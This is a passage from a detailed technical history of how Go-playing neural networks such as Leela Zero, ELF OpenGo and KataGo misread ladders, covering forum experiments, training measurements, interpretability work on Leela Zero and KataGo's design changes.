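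Leela Zero had no hand-coded ladder or liberty inputs because the project was meant to reproduce DeepMind's experiment. Its documentation opens by calling it a program with "no human provided knowledge". In the forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, dfan agreed that ladder inputs would make such programs stronger, but thought Leela Zero and ELF left them out partly to confirm that DeepMind's work could be repeated. A participant in *Leela Zero progress thread*, on another Go forum, called the weakness a design choice rather than a technical restriction.

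Some players proposed teaching Leela Zero about ladders. One suggested, half in jest, renaming the project "Leela One" if it did so. In *On the accuracy of winrates*, a user who had run into several failed ladders asked for built-in ladder logic like that of AQ, another Go program. The writer John Fairbairn thought the human shortcut of checking the ladder's diagonals would take little computation, since the program would need it only after an atari. Tryss, another forum member, replied that the search would have to check every atari it examined, so it was far from obvious that the program would be stronger with the same thinking time.

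According to moha, a few people with private versions had hard-coded only the scans along the diagonals, a simpler input than AlphaGo's ladder search, and this had worked. He gave no figures. But Leela Zero's documented inputs include no ladder or liberty plane, and its list of planned work doesn't mention one.

The project did enlarge the network, from five blocks to six, ten, fifteen, twenty and eventually forty. The volunteers started small because a small network produces games faster and makes bugs easier to fix. The step to twenty blocks brought no immediate gain in strength, although stronger networks followed.

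Leela Zero's volunteers also added games from ELF, an outside program, to its self-play training data and trained a 40-block network on the mixture. That network matched the newer version of ELF, which had been winning about 90 percent of its games against Leela Zero's best. The 40-block network ran at half the speed of a 20-block one, so for a while the project used it to generate training games for smaller networks.

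Games from ELF might have weakened the shared blind spot, because ELF seemed to make the opposite ladder mistakes. Nobody measured this effect separately from the effects of larger networks and longer training. One player wrote in the progress thread that ladders still "ruin the day" for the 40-block networks at times.

### One ladder, seven networks

In March 2020 an Australian 3-dan called xela compared seven Leela Zero networks on the same ladder, in *How LZ reads out ladders* (2020). The local position was this, with X for Black, O for White and White to play:

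```
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . X O O . . .
4  . . X X O X . .
3  . . . O X O . .
2  . . . X X O . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G H
```

White can play G4, which puts the black stone on F4 in atari and starts a ladder towards the upper right. The ladder works in one version of the position, where White has stones on P17 and R16, but fails in the other, where Black has ladder breakers on Q16 and R17. xela tested each version before White's atari and again after it, when Black has to decide whether to run to F5. xela ran seven networks on each of these four positions, for a total of 28 runs with 2,000 visits each.

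These are the results before the atari:

| Blocks (network) | Policy for G4, ladder works | Policy for G4, ladder broken | Visits to G4, ladder broken | Move chosen, ladder broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (45) | 28% | 29% | 239 | C3 |
| 5 (57) | 54% | 57% | 494 | C3 |
| 6 (91) | 53% | 54% | 494 | C6 |
| 10 (116) | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | G4 (mistake) |
| 15 (157) | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | G4 (mistake) |
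| 20 (173) | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | G4 (mistake) |
| 40 (258) | 97% | 3% | 4 | H3 |

In the first six networks, the policy for G4 hardly depended on whether the ladder worked. The 15-block network gave the move a slightly higher probability when it was a blunder. Only the 40-block network distinguished the two positions without search.

The smallest networks nevertheless avoided the mistake. Network 57 read the ladder out and rejected G4 after a little more than 500 visits. The 10-block network's policy gave Black's escape at F5 only 6 percent, against 71 percent for two invasions elsewhere, so the escape received 34 visits. The search followed the ladder for several steps but stopped too early, at a position that the network rated at 79 percent for White. This result is expected under the self-play argument, because the network had learned that Black normally abandons the stone.

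xela also noticed that once Black had run, the networks often gave continuing the ladder the highest probability, even where running in the first place had a low one. He suspected that strong networks rarely start bad ladders in self-play, so a ladder already under way usually deserves to continue.

More search did not reliably fix ladder mistakes. When the ladder worked, network 45 chose C3 instead of the correct G4. It still chose C3 after xela let it run for a million visits, of which 967,909 went to C3 and 13,831 to G4.

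xela wondered whether a bigger network might simply solve the problem, but cautioned that it would take many more positions to be sure. All 28 runs used one corner pattern and two arrangements of distant stones. The 40-block network had also trained for longer than the others, so the comparison can't separate size from training. Uberdude pointed out that it might only have learned that black stones in the upper right are good for Black in such ladders. He suggested moving them one point at a time to see whether the policy changed exactly where the ladder did. xela liked the idea, but the thread ends without that test. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* later traced Leela Zero's ladder judgements to a small set of the network's components.

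One reply already showed that a 40-block network could still misjudge the ladder. ez4u, a 6-dan in Tokyo, took the version in which the ladder works, let a later 40-block network play G4 for White, and then placed a black stone on P15, in the ladder's path. The network's top choice was a nearby answer at Q14, which doesn't repair the ladder. After 1.3 million visits to that answer, the search had tried Black's escape at F5 only three times. When ez4u played F5 for Black, White's estimated winning chances fell within 2,000 visits. A 15-block KataGo network handled the same position within 252 visits.

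## 2019 to 2023: ladder errors are measured and explained

Forum players had shown that zero-style programs misread particular ladders, but their reports gave no error rate. In February 2019 the ELF OpenGo team published results on 100 ladder positions, tracked over an entire training run. In 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited ELF OpenGo's ladders as an example of the flaws that remain in zero-style programs.

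### The ELF OpenGo experiment

The test positions came from CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other. An early version of ELF OpenGo, which Tian and colleagues call the prototype, had been playing there. The team collected 100 games that contained ladders and took the decisive position from each. Rotations and reflections gave eight versions of every position, or 800 in all.

The team then trained a new 20-block network from random play and tested it on these positions throughout training. Training lasted 1.5 million minibatches, and in each one the program adjusted the network's weights to fit 2,048 positions from recent self-play games. The team divided the learning rate, which sets the size of these adjustments, by ten after 500,000 minibatches and again after a million. Large adjustments give fast progress at first, and smaller ones later usually let a network settle on a more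 accurate solution.

Tian and colleagues measured how often the program chose a mistaken move when it searched with 1,600 visits and with 6,400. The mistake rate fluctuated widely. It generally fell while the learning rate stayed constant, rose after the learning rate was cut, and then fell again. The program usually made fewer mistakes with the larger search, but it still made some late in training. The paper plots the mistake rates but doesn't give their values in the text.

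The relapses are surprising because the program was getting stronger overall. It was as strong as the prototype after roughly a million minibatches and won 60 percent of games against it by the end of training. By minibatch 125,000, less than a tenth of the way through, it correctly predicted about 46 percent of professional moves, and this figure then stopped rising. Neither its win rate nor its prediction accuracy would have shown that its ladder reading was getting worse for part of the time.

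Tian and colleagues give no specific reason for the relapses, saying only that the large variance during training shows that the method is not fully understood. Smaller adjustments may have let the network fit ordinary positions more closely while worsening its fit to rare ones such as ladders, but the experiment did not test this.

The fluctuations are unlikely to come from sampling, since every version of the network faced the same positions. Sample size matters more when generalizing to other ladders, because the 800 positions contain only 100 independent cases, all from games on one server. These cases were also chosen because a ladder was decisive, so the mistake rate doesn't show how often ELF OpenGo lost games because of ladders.

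More search normally made the program much stronger. When the final network played against itself with twice as many visits on one side, that side won 80 to 90 percent of its games as White and 55 to 75 percent as Black. Going from 1,600 visits to 6,400 doubles the search twice, but the program still made ladder mistakes at 6,400.

### How it beat professionals anyway

The prototype's 20–0 record came from five games each against Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, who ranked between third and thirtieth in the world. According to Tian's slides on the project, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, the program used 80,000 visits per move, which took about 50 seconds on a single graphics processor, while the players had no time limit. The program searched fifty times as much as in the basic ladder test, and it used an earlier network.

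However, the slides also report 27 wins and no losses against Taiwanese professionals with only 2,000 visits per move. Ladder errors at around that level of search evidently did not stop the program from winning.

The prototype had the weakness too. In *Elf OpenGo paper released*, Uberdude tried both versions of the network on the fourth of the professional games. The older version favoured running from a ladder that worked, which only adds to the stones the opponent will capture. The newer one rejected the move after a few thousand visits, but he saw it briefly favour running at around 1,600.

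Tian writes in his slides that the team had not solved the ladder problem. He explains the program's strength by saying that it plays other moves to avoid ladders. The slides give no measurement of this, but it is plausible, because a player rarely has to start a ladder and an open board often has another move that is nearly as good. Losing a point or two by avoiding ladders matters little if the program gains much more elsewhere. Avoidance is less safe against an opponent who deliberately sets up a ladder, as the owners of Leela Zero had found.

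Wang and colleagues report that many kinds of programs struggle to judge ladders, especially fairly early in the game. At that stage the board is emptiest and ladders are longest. Wang and colleagues consider their own attack with ring-shaped groups more serious than other known weaknesses because it works even against a very large search, wins consistently, and does not depend on an exact position.

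### Distance and the number of steps

Limited range is the simplest explanation for these errors. Each convolution extends a stone's reach by one line, so in a network of the AlphaGo Zero type, with b residual blocks and one convolution before them, a stone can affect points up to 2b + 1 lines away. Opposite edges of the board are 18 lines apart.

| Blocks | Reach in points | Covers the whole board |
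|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | no |
| 6 | 13 | no |
| 10 | 21 | yes |
| 15 | 31 | yes |
| 20 | 41 | yes |
| 40 | 81 | yes |

Nine blocks are enough to carry information across the board, and ELF OpenGo had twenty. In xela's comparison of Leela Zero networks, those with 10, 15 and 20 blocks gave a ladder almost the same probability whether or not it worked. Limited range can therefore explain some errors by the 5-block and 6-block networks, but not those by the larger ones.

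Receiving information from a distant stone is not enough to read a ladder, because each move depends on the liberties that the previous one left. The ladder that starts with White's extension to D4 and runs to a ladder breaker on Q16 has 48 moves, so a network following it one move at a time would need 48 calculations in sequence. A 20-block network has 41 layers, so it would run out of layers before the end even if a single layer could work out a move.

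The network needs a shortcut, and one is possible because the ladder repeats the same shape every four moves. Twelve layers could each advance the ladder one step along the diagonal, but each would have to learn the same operation separately during training.

The signal must also be precise. In the O13 and P13 example from the first section, moving both stones up one line reverses the outcome, so a network that detects only that a white stone is somewhere along the path will misjudge one of the two positions.

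A similar build-up occurs in chess for a bishop's move, which is a much simpler diagonal than a ladder. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found a pattern in a convolutional chess network that represented possible diagonal moves. In the first layer, the pattern covered only moves of three squares or fewer, and the network needed several blocks to compute longer moves.

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right "inductive bias" for ladders and instead memorise particular situations. A network's inductive bias is the kind of rule its design makes it likely to learn. Convolutions favour rules about local shapes. The natural rule for a ladder is to repeat a step until something stops it, and a network with a fixed series of different layers has no simple way to express that. When Facebook AI Research (2019) announced the results, it said that the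 network probably learns ladders by brute force, with extra training for each extra length.

Network design makes a difference. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues could read the outcome of 80 percent of ladders from a network that included transformer blocks, which connect distant points directly, but only 59 percent from a purely convolutional network with the same number of blocks.

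But the networks David Wu trained to mark stones caught in ladders (see the previous section) show that convolutions can do more than memorise. Three or four residual blocks were enough for ladders of about ten spaces. The networks' predictions became less certain near the limit of their reach, where they gave a working ladder a probability of perhaps 70 percent instead of more than 95. The predictions were least certain when the decisive stone stood near the edge of the ladder's path, where a shift of one line can change the result. A 20-block network's failure to learn ladders from self-play must therefore have another cause as well.

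### What the search can see

A program can search a ladder that its network cannot judge directly, but Facebook AI Research argued that this often fails because tree search is probabilistic. Even if every correct move has a high probability, the chance of choosing all of them in a long sequence is low. The search divides its visits among several moves at every position rather than literally drawing moves at random, but the result is much the same.

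If each correct move receives a fixed share of the visits that reach its position, as assumed in the first section, the number of visits left after n moves is the starting number multiplied by that share to the power n. For 48 moves at 95 percent, 0.95⁴⁸ is about 0.085, so 136 of 1,600 visits reach the end. The table covers other shares and shorter sequences.

| Share for each correct move | Visits reaching move 12 (of 1,600) | Move 24 (of 1,600) | Move 48 (of 1,600) | Move 48 (of 6,400) |
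|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 865 | 467 | 136 | 546 |
| 90% | 452 | 128 | 10 | 41 |
| 80% | 110 | 8 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

If each move in the ladder receives 80 percent of the previous move's visits, quadrupling the total visits takes the search only about six moves deeper, or one and a half steps along the diagonal. Even with the 80,000 visits used in the professional games, only about two would reach the end of the ladder.

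This calculation only illustrates the problem and doesn't model ELF OpenGo. A real search shifts visits towards the moves that look best as its estimates change, and it doesn't have to reach the end of the ladder. If the network can judge a ladder correctly from three steps away, the search only has to cover the first 36 moves. At 80 percent per move, about one visit in 3,000 gets that far, so a search of 1,600 visits would probably miss the answer and one of 6,400 would probably find it. This could explain why extra search reduced but didn't eliminate the mistakes in Tian and colleagues' test.

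A low probability on one move can hinder the search as much as a long ladder can. In xela's test, the 10-block network gave Black's first escaping move a probability of 6 percent. If that move received 6 percent of the visits and each of the other 47 moves in a 48-move ladder received 95 percent, about nine visits would reach the end instead of 136. In ez4u's example, the search hardly tried the escape, so the failure had nothing to do with depth.

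Programmers can adjust the balance between trying unlikely moves and following likely ones by changing a constant in the PUCT formula, but a ladder needs both. Tian and colleagues explain that a low value leaves too little exploration, while a high one makes the search shallower. They chose 1.5 after comparing how strongly networks played overall.

The limits of search also affect training, because the policy learns to imitate the search. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022), a study of the board game Hex, found that the tree search discovers concepts before the network learns to encode them. If the same is true of ladders in Go, the network can't learn to judge a ladder from a search that stops halfway along it, because the search's visits will be distributed in much the same way whether or not there is a ladder breaker at the far end.

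### What the training games contain

Ladder positions are common. Ju and colleagues collected 1.655 million of them from a million games between strong online players. But players rarely play a long ladder out to the end, because a defender who sees that the ladder works doesn't run, and an attacker who sees that it fails doesn't start it.

In 2015, Tian and Zhu had blamed this scarcity for Darkforest's errors but did not test the idea. Wu's experiments came closer to testing it. He built a residual block that could carry information along an entire diagonal at once, which removed most of the difficulty caused by distance. A network with this block judged ladders well beyond the range of its convolutions when he trained it to mark stones caught in ladders, but one trained to predict professional moves did not learn ladders even with the block.

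So a suitable design was not enough when the training target provided too little incentive to use it. Wu suspected that this was because professionals mostly start ladders that work and escape from those that don't. A network can therefore predict their moves well from the local position, without information from the other side of the board.

He then gave a network an input that marked the groups caught in ladders. The network therefore did not have to read ladders itself, only to learn that this information mattered. It handled most ladders well, but in some test positions it still ran from a working ladder or failed to capture stones it could have taken. Wu attributed these mistakes to the training games, which contained few examples of what to do in such situations because professionals would not get into them.

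These networks learned from human games, so the results may not apply to self-play. Self-play has its own version of the problem, because two copies of a network with the same blind spot seldom play out the ladders that would expose it. If Tian is right that ELF OpenGo avoids ladders, this also keeps them out of its training games.

When a ladder does occur, the program learns from it slowly, because the result of a game doesn't show which moves were responsible. One of Tian's slides shows the program running from a ladder and losing, then running from a shorter one and losing, and finally not running. He comments that "value propagation is really slow" and that only one long path is correct.

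The network may first learn that a group is lost when the ladder is about to reach the edge. A search that starts a few moves earlier can then reach that position and evaluate it as lost. The network learns from this search, so the next one can start a little earlier still. Each round would add a few moves, which would fit the suggestion that each increase in ladder length needs more training. But the games must keep supplying examples, and a program that learns to abandon short ladders stops producing long ones.

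Tian and colleagues found only weak evidence that learning generally works backwards in this way. They had expected the network to learn the end of the game first, then the middle, then the opening. But it learned moves 61 to 120 about as fast as moves 121 to 180, and only the first 60 slightly later. They suggested that the network quickly learns easy situations at any stage and then concentrates on hard ones. A slow backward spread may therefore be peculiar to long forced sequences.

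The evidence suggests that a shortage of useful training examples is the main cause of ladder errors, and that searches that stop too early make the problem worse. The convolutional design also increases the number of examples needed. No experiment has separated these effects within self-play, where the network's play determines what it will be trained on next.

### Inside Leela Zero

All this evidence comes from the moves a program plays or the target it learns. In 2023 Haoxing Du, then an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the inside of a network to find out how it evaluates ladders. Du chose Leela Zero's largest network, which has 40 blocks and 256 channels at each layer, because it has no ladder input. The study used the network without tree search.

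Du generated pairs of boards that were identical except that one had a ladder breaker. Black, the attacker, had to decide whether to continue the ladder. Across 50 pairs, the geometric mean of the probability the network gave the continuing move was 39.7 percent without a ladder breaker and 3.4 percent with one. On these boards, the network could usually distinguish ladders that worked from ladders that didn't.

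Du first needed to know whether the values in the network's intermediate layers could be interpreted. The logit lens, a method from research on language models, feeds the values from an intermediate layer straight into the final output layers, skipping the layers in between. Du did much the same with Leela Zero's policy. In two example positions, the best moves stood out after about ten blocks, but the output as a whole did not closely resemble the final policy until after block 30.

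This works because each residual block adds its result to its input rather than replacing it. Information about a point on the board mostly stays at that point, and a channel often keeps the same meaning across many blocks. Du could therefore look for a channel that represented the network's judgement of the ladder.

The main tool was activation patching. Du ran the network on the board without a ladder breaker, but replaced some of its internal numbers with those it had produced on the board with one. If the policy then changed as though the ladder breaker were present, the replaced numbers must have carried that information. Du measured the effect as

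(log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without)

where p is the probability of continuing the ladder. An effect of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and 100 percent means that it had the same effect as adding the ladder breaker.

Replacing channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9 percent, the largest of any channel. With Du's average figures, that corresponds to a fall in the move's probability from about 40 percent to 6 percent. The replacement changed 1,805 numbers, five for each point on the board, out of about 3.7 million that the 40 blocks produce. The next largest effect was 15.7 percent, for channel 244.

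The judgement also formed very early. In one of Du's examples, the ladder breaker was so far away that it needed at least four blocks to affect the move, and by the fifth block channel 118 already looked completely different on the two boards. The use of this information was much more spread out, with many later blocks making small contributions to the final policy.

However, channel 118 does not recognise ladders. When Du moved one of the black stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely but the channel hardly changed. It seems to indicate that a white stone lies in a certain direction, and other parts of the network must determine whether that matters. This is more like the human shortcut of checking the diagonals than like reading the moves, although Du's experiments can't show how close the resemblance is. A harder test would place stones of both colours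 along the ladder's path, as in the O13 and P13 example, where a simple check fails.

The channel also covers only one of the four diagonal directions. A separate preliminary study by Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver H found what appear to be similar early channels for the other three. A person who understands a ladder running to the upper right can immediately judge one running to the lower left, but the network has to learn each direction separately, so it needs more examples.

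How the network computes channel 118 remains mostly unexplained. Du traced the channel to 154 combinations of block and channel in the first four blocks. Keeping only these connections reproduced an effect of 31.5 percent, about two-fifths of the full 79.9 percent. Du also did not explain how the network recognises the start of a ladder.

Du's result also leaves a gap at long distances, and applies most directly to ladder breakers at short and medium range. The early version of channel 118 reaches only eleven lines, so it cannot show at D4 that there is a stone on Q16. For a ladder that long, later blocks must carry the information the rest of the way, or the network must use something else.

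Du had also restricted the boards to two starting lengths, because the network judged both shorter and longer ladders much worse. A general method should instead do better on longer starting ladders, because more of their stones are already on the board and there is less left to read. Du attributed the errors to the rarity of such positions in training, since players almost never play ladders out. This agrees with Wu's results and with the suspicion that the network partly relies on familiar situations.

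Because of this restriction, the study explains how Leela Zero gets ladders right but not why it gets them wrong. A mistake could arise because channel 118 fails to register a ladder breaker, or because the channel is correct but the later blocks give it too little weight.

Research on chess networks makes the second possibility plausible. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) also used activation patching and found that a network from the Leela Chess Zero project represents future moves internally and uses them to choose its next move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles for which such a network appears to find the right move partway through its computation and then abandon it, and concluded that the look-ahead can work normally while learned preferences override it. Wu's network, which was given the correct answer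 about a ladder and sometimes ran anyway, may have failed in a similar way. Checking this in Leela Zero would require repeating Du's replacements on ladders that the network misjudges.

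## 2019 to 2021: KataGo adds ladder and liberty inputs to self-play

David Wu's earlier networks, trained on professional games, sometimes ran from a working ladder even when an input marked the group as lost. Wu expected a network to learn what the input meant much faster from its own games, where it could make the mistake and lose the stones. KataGo, which he first described in February 2019, combines such inputs with self-play.

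Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games, but its network also receives a few facts that ordinary code computes from the board. It is therefore not strictly a zero-style program, and Wu admits that these inputs are "arguably less in the spirit" of learning from zero. He wanted self-play to require less computation. DeepMind's main AlphaZero run had taken about 41 years of processor time on Google's specialised chips, while KataGo's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. KataGo generated 4.2 million games, about a fifth as many as ELF OpenGo, and became slightly stronger than that program.

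### Ladder, liberty and safe-area inputs

Under area scoring, KataGo's network uses 18 input planes, fewer than half of AlphaGo's 48:

| Number of planes | What they mark |
|---|---|
| 1 | Points on the board |
| 2 | The player's own stones and the opponent's |
| 3 | Groups with one, two and three liberties |
| 1 | Moves that would illegally repeat a position |
| 5 | The last five moves |
| 3 | Stones that a ladder can capture now, one turn ago and two turns ago |
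| 1 | Moves that catch the opponent in a ladder |
| 2 | Areas that are unconditionally safe for each player |

The first plane is there because KataGo trains on boards of every size from 9x9 to 19x19.

KataGo's liberty planes mark groups with one, two or three liberties, whereas AlphaGo's distinguished every number up to seven. In the capturing race from the first section, Black has five liberties and White has four, so KataGo's planes mark neither group. The network has to count the liberties itself until one side is down to three. The planes help with large groups that are nearly out of liberties, such as the group in atari that Leela Zero missed. Wu said that networks count liberties well on small groups but struggle with large, sprawling ones. As far as he could tell, the inputs entirely removed blind spots about liberty shortages, although KataGo later turned out to misjudge large ring-shaped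 groups.

The safe-area planes mark groups that Wu calls "pass-alive", together with the areas they surround. The opponent cannot capture such a group even if its owner always passes. The black group with eyes at A1 and C1 in the first section is pass-alive.

These planes can't identify a seki. Under Wolf's definition, either side in a seki could capture the other's stones if it were allowed to move repeatedly, so neither group is pass-alive. The same is true of two groups in a capturing race. An unmarked group isn't necessarily in danger, because most healthy groups in the middle of a game haven't yet completed two eyes.

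### The ladder routine

*board.py*, a file from the experimental project that grew into KataGo, contains a ladder routine that plays out the chase by much the same rules as Fuego's. If the attacker moves first against a group with two liberties, the routine tries filling each liberty and returns a list of the moves that work. Later in the chase, it stops if the two liberties are not adjacent and each has three empty neighbours, because the attacker can fill only one and the group escapes through the other. When it has to try both liberties, it starts with the one that looks more useful to the defender.

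The routine treats some positions as escapes as a precaution. In a ko, the players could capture back and forth forever, so the rules forbid an immediate recapture. If the attacker's last move leaves a ko, the routine assumes that the defender escapes, because the program should not rely on a ladder that depends on a ko. The file also has an exception for groups caught between two kos, which a comment calls "not complete". In this version the exception never applies, because its first test rejects empty points, and a liberty is always empty.

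The routine also counts a group as safe if capturing it requires a move that doesn't give atari. Players often capture stones this way, using a loose net.

Like Fuego's routine, it can also make the opposite error and miss an escape that starts with a threat elsewhere. It does not check whether the stones are worth capturing.

### From the board to the policy

Before the ladder from the first section starts, White has a stone on C4, Black has stones on B4, C3 and D3, and it is Black's turn. The white stone has two liberties, C5 and D4, so the routine tries both.

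If Black plays D4, White extends to C5 and has three liberties, so this attack fails. If Black plays C5, the routine follows the chase to the far corner, where Black captures, so the plane for capturable stones gets a 1 at C4 and the plane for ladder moves gets a 1 at C5. If White has a stone on Q16, both points get a 0.

As with AlphaGo's ladder planes, the network no longer needs to carry this information across twelve lines of the board. Once Black has played C5, White can likewise tell from the mark at C4 whether running would fail.

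The planes for earlier turns show when a ladder has changed. If White has just placed the stone on Q16, the current plane has a 0 at C4 while the plane for one turn ago still has a 1, so the network can detect that White's last move broke the ladder. But no plane marks the points where a stone would break a ladder, so the program finds Q16 only if the network infers the connection between Q16 and the ladder or the search tries the move.

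KataGo recomputes the planes for every position the search evaluates. This removes much of the problem of depth, because the routine has already followed all 48 moves and the search doesn't have to. Wu pointed out that a program without this input may solve a ladder in one variation and then misjudge the same ladder in dozens or hundreds of others, since the search has to read it from scratch each time. A person reads the ladder once and returns to it only when a move could change the result.

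The network still has to learn what the marks mean. A 1 at C5 means Black can capture a stone, but Black may have a bigger move elsewhere. When KataGo starts training, its weights are random and the mark has no useful effect on the policy. Some games then include the capture and others include a doomed attempt to escape, and the network learns from the results when each move is good.

Wu also added bad moves to the training data. In 2.5 percent of positions, KataGo tries an alternative move, drawn from its policy or occasionally at random, and runs a full search to find the best reply. This produces examples of how to punish moves it would not normally play, which could include running from a working ladder. Wu added these branches mainly to make KataGo better at analysing human games and doubted that they had much effect on its overall strength.

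### Global pooling

The ladder planes carry one kind of information across the board, while global pooling, another of Wu's changes, lets the network learn which information to share.

Three blocks in the 20-block network contain global pooling. Each sets aside 64 of its 256 planes and computes three numbers from each plane: the mean, the maximum, and the mean multiplied by a factor that depends on board size. A matrix of learned weights turns these 192 numbers into one number for each of the other 192 planes. The network then adds each number to every point on its plane.

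Global pooling is useful in a ko because the best threat may be on the far side of the board. The player who can't recapture immediately makes a threat elsewhere, then takes the stone back after the opponent answers. In Wu's earlier networks, one of the pooled planes learned to mark important kos. When a ko appeared, the policy started to favour threats all over the board, including some too far away for convolutions to have carried the information easily.

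But pooling discards where each stone is. If a plane marks white stones, moving one from Q16 to a point outside the ladder's path leaves the plane's mean and maximum unchanged. The earlier layers must have detected that the stone breaks a ladder before pooling can transmit that information.

Liberties raise a similar difficulty. A network can count marked points by averaging over the board, since a plane with a 1 on five points and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 5/361. But if the plane marks the liberties of several groups, the mean combines them all. The network would first have to separate one group from the rest, which is hard when the group winds across the board.

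Wu had tried a more direct solution in 2018, which KataGo doesn't use. "Chain pooling" took the maximum only over connected stones, so information could reach every stone in a group in one step. The network did better in test positions with large capturing races and also found distant moves that made a second eye. But it won only 292 of 600 games against the version without chain pooling, and Wu estimated that the operation took several times as much computation as an ordinary convolution. He thought these positions might be too rare to matter much, or the change might have made the network worse at other things.

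### Ownership prediction

KataGo predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, as a number from −1 (the opponent) to 1 (the player to move). Training compares each prediction with the final board.

If o is the actual owner of a point (1 or −1) and ô is the prediction, the error for that point is

−[(1 + o)/2 · log((1 + ô)/2) + (1 − o)/2 · log((1 − ô)/2)]

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual owner. A prediction of 0.9, for instance, corresponds to a probability of 95 percent.

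Suppose the network gives a 30-stone group a 95 percent chance of surviving and is equally confident about the rest of the board. The opponent captures the group, but the other 331 points turn out as predicted. Each point in the group contributes an error of about 3.0, and each of the others about 0.05. The group covers 8 percent of the board but accounts for 84 percent of the total error.

Wu notes that each game provides only one win or loss to learn from, while every move provides a whole distribution of search visits for training the policy. KataGo stored about 57 positions per game, so dozens of training examples shared the same result.

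Corrections to the ownership output are also more local than corrections to the value output. The ownership output for a point depends directly on the numbers at that point in the final layers, so the correction for an error applies first to those numbers and then, through the earlier convolutions, to the surrounding area. The value output depends on averages over the whole board, so the correction for an error is spread over every point, and the network needs many games to learn which groups were responsible.

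Wu offers this explanation as an intuition, without formal evidence. It seems right for a large group whose death decides the game.

These comparisons require complete games, so KataGo doesn't resign during self-play. It also gets a small bonus for a better final score. Without the bonus, a program that is far ahead might let the opponent capture a group it could easily save, and the final board would make the group look weak when it wasn't.

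Ownership prediction can't correct a blind spot that both sides share. When one side abandons a stone that could have escaped a ladder, the final board matches the prediction, so training reinforces the mistake. Ownership prediction can help locate the error only after another move exposes it.

### What the changes were worth

Wu tested the main changes by removing each one in turn and repeating part of the training. He measured strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a player rated 161 points higher than an opponent wins about 72 percent of games. The version with all the changes reached 1329 Elo.

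| Left out | Elo | Loss | Estimated speed-up from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-specific inputs and passing rules | 1168 | 161 | 1.55 times |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 176 | 1.60 times |
| Ownership and score predictions | 1139 | 190 | 1.65 times |

The first test doesn't show how much the ladder inputs helped, because it removed them together with the liberty and safe-area planes, an input that helps the network handle odd and even scores, and some special rules about passing at the end of the game. The ladder planes could account for most of the 161 points or hardly any of them.

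Even a separate test of the ladder and liberty inputs would have measured only their effect on average strength, against other versions of KataGo that don't deliberately create difficult ladders. A rare but serious mistake may have little effect on average strength, just as AlphaGo's liberty inputs had little effect on move prediction.

The network without global pooling learned faster at first and fell behind only later. Wu suggested that information about the whole board may not help much while play is still weak. He also left pooling in the value output, so the test doesn't measure all of pooling's benefits. Removing the ownership and score predictions also removed the bonus for a better score, because KataGo could no longer estimate the score, so that test measured the combined effect.

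Wu estimated that KataGo needed about a fifth of Leela Zero's self-play computation to reach the level of a strong professional. Changes that gave the network more information about the whole board, or more to learn from each game, contributed at least as much to this reduction as the Go-specific inputs did.

### The ladders that remained

Wu said that a program with the ladder input never mishandled common ladders, as far as he could tell, and that it judged tactics that depended on them well. This agrees with ez4u's example, in which a KataGo network quickly handled a ladder that a larger Leela Zero network had misjudged.

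But Wu also found that the input could make the program worse at some rare positions. Occasionally a player should chase stones in a ladder that doesn't work, because the ataris along the way help to kill another group on the far side of the board, as in a famous game by Lee Sedol. A network that has learned to avoid broken ladders gives the chase a low probability, so the search spends little effort on it. A network without the input may explore the chase further because it can't determine whether the ladder works. Wu accepted this disadvantage because he estimated that ordinary ladders are at least a hundred times as common.

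The forum thread *Interesting ladder position accidentally found by Uberdude* contains another difficult case. White has to decide whether a ladder works and how to continue, which takes a person about five moves of reading. According to one post, even a recent KataGo could not easily find the answer, but Leela Zero's network 258 could. Network 258, the 40-block network in xela's test, had no ladder input.

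The clearest report came from sunshower in December 2021, in the Life In 19x19 thread *KataGo Ladder Blindness*. About six months earlier, sunshower had played a KataGo network against Leela Zero and noticed that KataGo chose a losing move because it misjudged a ladder that would arise later. sunshower waited to see whether further training would fix the problem, but the highest-rated 40-block network at the time still chose the move after more than 500,000 playouts.

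Another reader couldn't find the ladder in the position. sunshower explained that it appeared a few moves later. Wu replied that KataGo was misreading "a deep ladder breaker tactic" and that this was "not exactly a blind spot".

His distinction makes sense given how the inputs work. The routine examines groups already on the board, but a plan can lead to a ladder around stones that neither player has placed yet. The ladder planes don't show that future ladder when the plan begins, so the network has to predict from the surrounding stones that it will arise and whether it will work. Leela Zero had the same long-distance problem.

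The search can find the answer by playing out the plan, since the routine will judge the ladder correctly once it appears. But if the ladder starts after eight moves, and each of those moves receives a fifth of the visits that reach its position, only about one visit in 400,000 reaches the ladder. If the other variations look good, even a search of 500,000 visits may still favour the wrong first move.

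Forcing moves can make a correct ladder input misleading even when the ladder is already on the board. In the ladder at C4, White might have a move near Q16 that both breaks the ladder and threatens black stones. Until White plays it, the input correctly shows that Black can catch the stone at C4. If Black responds to the move by capturing that stone, White can carry out the threat near Q16. A plan that assumes Black can capture the stone without losing anything elsewhere is therefore wrong.

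sunshower also found that an older KataGo network, the last one from before the project began sharing its training among many volunteers' computers, had no trouble with the position. The mistake therefore wasn't inevitable for a KataGo network, and sunshower wondered whether continued training could introduce new blind spots. ELF OpenGo's ladder mistakes had also increased at times while the program was getting stronger. One position can't show whether the same was happening to KataGo, since the older network may have done worse on other ladders. Wu said he would see whether the position could serve as a training example.

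## 2019 to 2025: seki and other rare standoffs

KataGo's network receives precomputed ladder results as input but nothing similar for seki, so it has to learn from its own games which standoffs will last. It seems to handle common shapes well, but its evaluations of unusual ones are less reliable. In one famous problem, it was almost useless until Wu trained it on that position.

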